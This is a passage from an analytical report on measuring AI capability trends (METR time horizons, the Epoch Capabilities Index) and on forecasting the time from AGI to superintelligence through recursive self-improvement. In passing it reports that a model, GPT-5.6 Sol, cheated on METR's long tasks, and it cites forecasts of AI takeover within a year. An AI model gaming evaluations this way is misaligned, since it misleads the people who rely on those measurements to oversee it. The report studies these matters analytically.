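Log-odds have no such ceiling. If a system is right with probability *p*, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). A system that gives three right answers for every mistake has log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose a system's log-odds rise by 1 every year, which multiplies its right answers per mistake by about 2.7.

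| Year | Log-odds | Accuracy | Points gained that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 11.9% | – |
| 1 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

If experts score 90%, the system passes them in the fifth year, when its yearly gain in accuracy is less than a third of its peak. The accuracy graph shows a slowdown at human level, while the log-odds graph is a straight line. But log-odds aren't the single correct scale either. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 98% and its log-odds stop at 3.9.

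In the ImageNet contest, programs name the object in a photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) counts an answer as right if any of five guesses is correct. Five untrained people had a median accuracy of 81%, and the better of two trained annotators reached 94.9%. AI took more than 14 years to pass the untrained median, in 2012, and only three more to pass the better trained annotator.

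| Year | Best program's error | Accuracy points gained per year | Log-odds | Log-odds gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 0.93 | – |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 6.5 | 1.71 | 0.39 |
| 2015 | 4.5% | 3.6 | 3.06 | 0.45 |

Progress on the way to trained human level slowed by nearly half when measured by accuracy, but sped up slightly when measured in log-odds. AI Impacts adds that accuracy rose more slowly from 2015 to 2020, but it had at most 4.5 percentage points left to gain. To keep the same pace in log-odds, programs would have had to cut their error rate to about 0.5% by 2020, and a few mislabelled photographs could have made that impossible. AI Impacts gives no figure for 2020, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown was real.

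### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids the ceiling by measuring how long a task takes people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

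p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply that β is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

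METR's original 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about threefold a year. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

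The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Scoring matters even more for some models. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

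The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This would make steady improvement look like a slowdown at around 30 minutes. But horizons have grown faster since the best models passed that length, so if anything the graph understates how much progress sped up.

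In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Longer tasks are expensive to time, and *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most tasks of 16 hours or more aren't fully self-contained, because they depend on colleagues, earlier decisions or knowledge of a particular company.

Human time is even harder to use as a measure for tasks that nobody can do. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but that doesn't tell us how many hours a capable person would need, or whether any number would be enough. So the time horizon works worst for tasks beyond the best experts, which is where the slowdown argument predicts slower progress. AI judges could instead estimate how hard each task is, but then the results might no longer be in human hours.

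### A single scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI describes how a similar index for mathematics works in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The log-odds of a right answer are a(θ − b), so each extra point of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds on a given question, whether the model is weak or strong. When models approach 100% on an easy test, harder tests that some of the same models have taken can extend the scale.

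Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, has the highest score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, at 162.5. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year.

The newer trend has been steady. The best score rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and it rose 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5. No model beat Fable 5 in the two months after its release, but early 2025 also had a gap of over three months between record scores.

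The index becomes unreliable when the benchmarks run out of hard enough questions, because a question that every leading model gets right doesn't help rank them. The 90% interval for Fable 5 already runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to about five and a half months of gains on the trend.

### Evidence that progress sped up

To test whether the pace of progress had changed, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared the curve's predictions with the next six months of results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This tests how well each curve forecasts rather than how closely it fits old data.

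| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Sped up |
| METR's time horizon, in logarithms | Mostly software tasks | Sped up |
| Mathematics index | Competition and harder problems | Sped up |
| WeirdML V2 index | Writing code in five attempts, without outside tools | Steady |

For the three measures that sped up, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The date of the change is also uncertain, because an earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the ECI sped up in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

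Epoch AI was looking for acceleration, and only two of its eight curves could have shown a slowdown. Of the other six, one was a straight line and five could only bend upwards or stay straight. But one of the two that could have shown a slowdown, the pair of lines, gave the best forecasts, and it showed acceleration.

This fits badly with the idea that progress slows when developers move from imitation to reinforcement learning, since the faster trend began around the time of that move. But developers also started letting models think for longer before answering, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the speedup.

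Progress at one company, Anthropic, shows signs of a second acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

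Public ECI scores show something similar. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year from there to Fable 5. Part of this faster rise was catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 when it came out. The best score from any company didn't start rising faster over that period.

### The curve that was supposed to flatten

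In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data could equally well support a coming plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest being GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate growth had already begun to slow.

Ge and colleagues got a different answer from METR partly because they minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Their method gives recent models far more weight. For example, predicting 10 minutes for an old model whose horizon was 5 minutes is off by 100% but adds only 25 to the total error, while predicting 190 minutes for a new model whose horizon was 160 is off by only 19% but adds 900.

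An S-shaped curve of this kind is steepest at half its ceiling. The best horizons around June 2025 were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling would be three to four hours. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours even with cheating counted as failure, about three times that ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about ten times it. METR's tasks changed between those two measurements, but no plausible error in the human times would bring both horizons under four hours.

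Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts were. They were right about the fragility. METR itself doesn't fit S-shaped curves because the early part of one looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Their second model is more relevant to the slowdown argument. It multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. Basic ability grows fastest in November 2024, and reasoning then drives progress until its own growth peaks in June 2026. After that, progress levels off unless there is another breakthrough of the same size. This could explain why the best systems kept improving while pre-training brought smaller gains. But the model dates the bend without reference to human ability. It also limits the growth in horizons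 after June 2026 to little more than a factor of two, which already looks too low.

### A model's best and its reliable performance

A model that can solve a problem may still fail it on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model tried each question six times.

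The strictest score is the chance that four attempts at each of the four questions, 16 in all, are all correct. Suppose a model gets one question right in five of six attempts and never misses the other three. The chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15, or 33%, so the model's score for the whole group is also 33%.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
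|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 100% | 49.7% |

The same improvement looks very different from column to column. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the single-attempt score rose by 7.7 points and the score for succeeding on all 16 attempts rose by 24 points. The score for succeeding on at least one attempt didn't change, so a graph of that score alone would show a plateau.

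Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at simple things. The average person got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models do. Because nobody asked people to answer the same questions repeatedly, the exam can't show whether models are less consistent than people.

It does show that a single "human level" means little. Visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, while on a larger set of candidate questions people did best on the visual ones. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. METR's 50% horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. METR reports similar trends at 50% and 80% success, but measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them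 very short.

### Fields without automatic checks

Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can easily train on checked answers. AI progress may not have sped up in fields without such checks. There is little evidence on those fields, and most of it compares levels of ability instead of growth rates.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier METR research found that time horizons grew exponentially in several other fields, though their lengths varied widely. It also found that agents do much worse when people judge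 the whole result than when a program checks it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks implied.

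If that continued, it would be evidence against Barak's suspicion that messy conditions shorten the tasks models can handle by a constant factor. But four months is a short time, and the benchmark side of the comparison is extrapolated from ECI scores. I would treat it as only a hint, though the best current one, that growth is slower in work that is hard to check.

### How large a kink could go unnoticed?

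None of these measures shows a bend near expert level, but neither the ECI nor the time horizon has a defined expert level. They can only show whether progress slowed during the years when models were passing experts in some fields. They also measure results without accounting for the resources used, so rapid growth in computation could hide diminishing returns from it.

A recent slowdown would not show up yet either. If ECI growth had halved when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the expected best score in early December would be about 165.4, compared with 168.8 on the old trend. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that date runs from 165.2 to 175.0, so the lower score would still fall inside it. After a full year at half the old rate, the gap would be 7 points and much easier to detect.

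There is hardly any progress curve to examine for work that depends on judgement. METR's new tasks show that models are still below human level at some of this work, so a slowdown beyond human level couldn't have appeared there yet.

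## How long would it take to get from AGI to superintelligence?

Forecasts range from less than a year to many years. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up AI research and whether the speedup will outweigh the research's growing difficulty.

### A formula for the gap

Suppose superintelligence is *D* years beyond AGI at the old pace, meaning the pace at which AI improved while it still had human examples to learn from and gave researchers little help. Let *k* be the factor by which progress slows without those examples, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up research. Then

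gap = D × k / s

If *D* is six years and *k* is 3, the gap is 18 years without help from AI. If AI triples the pace of research, the gap falls to six years. The three cases below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Case | k | s | Gap if D is 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large slowdown, little help from AI | 3 | 1.5 | 12 years |
| Slowdown and help cancel out | 3 | 3 | 6 years |
| Small slowdown, a lot of help from AI | 1.5 | 10 | 11 months |

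A *k* of 3 would match a very successful catch-up economy that has reached the frontier. A *k* of 1.5 roughly matches Mansfield's finding that copying a product costs 65% as much as inventing it. In mathematics *k* may be close to 1, since progress there hasn't visibly slowed, although it could be higher if rising spending has offset a slowdown.

Treating *s* as constant is a large simplification, because better AI should give researchers more help. Suppose *k* stays at 3, while *s* starts at 1.5 and doubles after each of the six years' worth of progress. The first year's worth then takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Crossing the whole gap takes just under four years instead of 12. The first sixth of the distance takes more than half of that time, so the total depends most on the values of *k* and *s* soon after AGI.

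*k* isn't constant either. It is probably higher in fields where feedback is slow, and it could rise as AI gets further from anything people have written about. A high *k* also delays the better systems that would raise *s*. If superintelligence has to excel at nearly everything, the field with the longest gap determines when it arrives. An AI might be far beyond people in mathematics for years before it is far beyond them in business.

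### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

The most detailed evidence on *s* comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

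The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

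The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used these figures to estimate that *s* is currently about 1.7 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives roughly the same value.

These numbers also give a little evidence about *k*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI's help accounts for a factor of 1.7, all other changes together account for a factor of only about 1.1. Any new slowdown from the loss of human examples must therefore have been small or offset by something else. But this applies only to well-specified tasks. The earlier period also already included a year of reasoning models, so part of the slowdown could have come before the comparison began.

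Faster coding alone can't raise *s* very far. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the extreme case in which other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, a project that took 100 days takes 55, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. A commenter on his analysis described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. To raise *s* from 1.7 to 10, AI would have to help with nearly everything researchers do, including deciding what to try.

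### Can AI do the research itself?

To do the research itself, AI would also need research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends to estimate when AI could replace a company's human researchers.

| Trend | When AI could replace the researchers |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste | By the end of 2027 |
| How much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
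| How far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| How much each extra ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI already helped a year ago |

The first three extrapolations leave out any further speedup from automation, so progress could be faster than they project. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge.

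It is also unclear how good AI's research taste is now. When Lifland and colleagues match their full model to METR's estimate, they typically find that in September 2026 AI had about as much taste as a median researcher. But they infer this from the pace of progress rather than testing the skill directly.

How high *s* can go depends partly on what AI research requires. If progress comes mostly from small improvements, AI could speed up research a great deal without being very original. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, AI would help less, because people might still have to supply them.

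Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small improvements, and less to breakthroughs such as the Transformer. That is a reason to expect a high *s*, at least until small improvements become hard to find.

### When would progress feed on itself?

Better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI. This feedback makes progress accelerate only if the research doesn't get harder too quickly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, Forethought, 2025) examines this condition for improvements in software alone, with no increase in the number of chips.

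Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But if AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. If *r* is greater than 1, this ratio is less than 1 and progress accelerates.

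The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 17 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 15.5 years |

A constant *k* lengthens every doubling by the same proportion, so it delays an explosion but doesn't prevent one. If *k* grew as AI moved further from human knowledge, each doubling would need more work than the table shows, and progress could slow down instead of accelerating.

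The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. But they would share the same chips, so each would have half as much computation for experiments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore gives more weight to research taste, which lets developers learn more from each experiment. In its fastest scenarios, AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, even without more chips or better coding. If taste improves too slowly to offset that difficulty, the intelligence explosion can stall until developers have more computation.

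### What forecasters expect

Cotton-Barratt expected the transition from AGI to superintelligence to take several years. In July 2026, Ord said that an intelligence explosion probably won't happen but is still credible. He doubts that coding is the main bottleneck, because researchers also have to spot important conceptual problems and invent new designs. He thinks growing complexity or fundamental limits might flatten progress even if AI could replace researchers completely. But he takes seriously the possibility of five years' worth of progress in one year.

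The AI Futures Project has published more specific estimates. Its milestones start with an Automated Coder, which could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. Next comes a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make the human researchers unnecessary too. Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is somewhat stronger than AGI as defined here. A superintelligence's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

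In December 2025, Eli Lifland estimated a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three years. He started from a model's estimates of 26% and 43%, and raised both because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. An Automated Coder would probably come before AGI, so getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less time than these figures suggest.

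METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to expect much faster progress. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they see a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also cite a simple model by Davidson, which gives about a year to superintelligence if software progress does feed on itself.

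A surprise this large is a reason both to change the forecast and to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. They also rely heavily on METR's 80% guess, which METR itself considers very uncertain.

The model's forecasts have depended heavily on a single assumption before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that changing the assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since given more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, which is easier to connect to full automation of coding.

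Slow feedback would also make the forecast date considerably later. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the model with two kinds of research taste. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large training run, which researchers can check fairly quickly. The other is judging whether a higher score means a better system in real use, which is much harder to check. The variant forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027 if both kinds improve as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if the second improves only a sixth as fast.

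That is 27 months instead of seven, counting from November 2026, when ronbodkin published the model. The slower rate is an assumption, but the result shows that a high *k* for a single skill could delay AI a great deal even if AI research sped up everywhere else.

Several other forecasters expect fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who once argued for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts are about when events will happen, not how long after AGI they will happen.

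Forecasters have also used the AI Futures Project's model to test policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short in this fast scenario because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

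### Four routes and seven obstacles

*From AGI to ASI*, published by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind in June 2026, describes four ways to get from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Developers could keep increasing computation, data and model size. They could find a kind of AI that learns differently from today's. Many AGI systems could work together as an organisation that is more capable than any of them. Or AI could improve the next generation of AI. The four can happen at the same time and reinforce each other, so an obstacle to one need not stop the others.

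In this account, AI can improve itself by writing better code and by producing proofs, tools and worked solutions that later systems learn from, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned from its own games. Groups of AI systems can also specialise, which frees resources for more systems and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues compare these mechanisms with genetic evolution, cultural evolution and the human division of labour.

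They name seven obstacles but don't predict how large each will be. The table lists the obstacles by how they would affect the formula, which is not part of the paper.

| Obstacle | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | Raises *k*, unless simulations or AI-generated data can replace human data |
| AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Raises *k*, especially in science |
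| Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | Raises *k* and keeps *s* low |
| Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out | Makes progress slow down with distance, even if *k* and *s* start well |
| Money, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Slows the training runs and experiments that AI researchers need |
| Neural networks turn out not to be enough | Mostly delays AGI itself |
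| Companies or governments deliberately slow AI | Adds time that the formula leaves out |

The second obstacle is the closest to the argument about human examples. People formed concepts such as energy and inflation from their experience of the world, whereas language models learned them ready-made. If models can't form new concepts of comparable value, they might combine human ideas very well but still stop making progress in a field that needs a new concept. Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning from interaction with the world might overcome this obstacle.

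Genewein and colleagues find it plausible that AGI would speed up AI research even if it were no better at research than people, because developers could run many fast copies. But even digital researchers have to wait for large experiments to finish, and building better chips takes physical work. Genewein and colleagues say self-improvement could lead to explosive growth, fizzle out quickly or do anything in between.

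### Could many copies of an AGI already be a superintelligence?

Some definitions of superintelligence don't require any individual AI to improve. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system would also have to finish in about a tenth of the time or less. A large enough collection of human-level systems might meet this definition.

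For example, 30,000 experts working for ten years do 300,000 years of work. To do as much in one year, an AI system would need the working capacity of 300,000 experts. Suppose a developer can run 20,000 copies of an expert-level AGI at five times human speed, which equals the capacity of 100,000 experts. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, the developer could reach the capacity of 300,000 experts within about ten months on the same budget, without making any copy more intelligent.

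An organisation of AI copies would have several advantages over a human one of the same size. A developer can copy an experienced system along with everything it remembers, and what one copy learns can go to all the others. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every worker, instead of relying on layers of managers as a human does.

Extra copies add working capacity, but they have the same training and may share the same blind spots. Adding more won't correct a mistake they all make, and it may not solve a problem that needs an idea none of them would have. Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear how much a group of nearly identical models gains by working together. Some work also has to happen in order, and extra copies can't make a drug trial finish sooner.

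The time needed also depends on how AGI is defined. Genewein and colleagues define it as an AI at the level of the median human. A million copies of such a system would lack the skills of a specialised research field, so they would first have to become experts, though much of that would be catch-up progress. Under the stronger definition used in this report, the copies would start much closer to superintelligence.

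*D* therefore depends on how superintelligence is defined as much as on the technology. If it means outperforming a large organisation, *D* might be less than a year, and reaching it might mostly require running more copies. If it means being far better than the best human at each kind of thinking, more copies alone may never be enough, and *D* could be many years.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, avoids this problem by measuring AI's effect on the outside world. She asks how much progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year once AI could do all of their intellectual work, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. A million copies of an AI that together produced ten years of progress in one year would count the same as a single brilliant system that did so.
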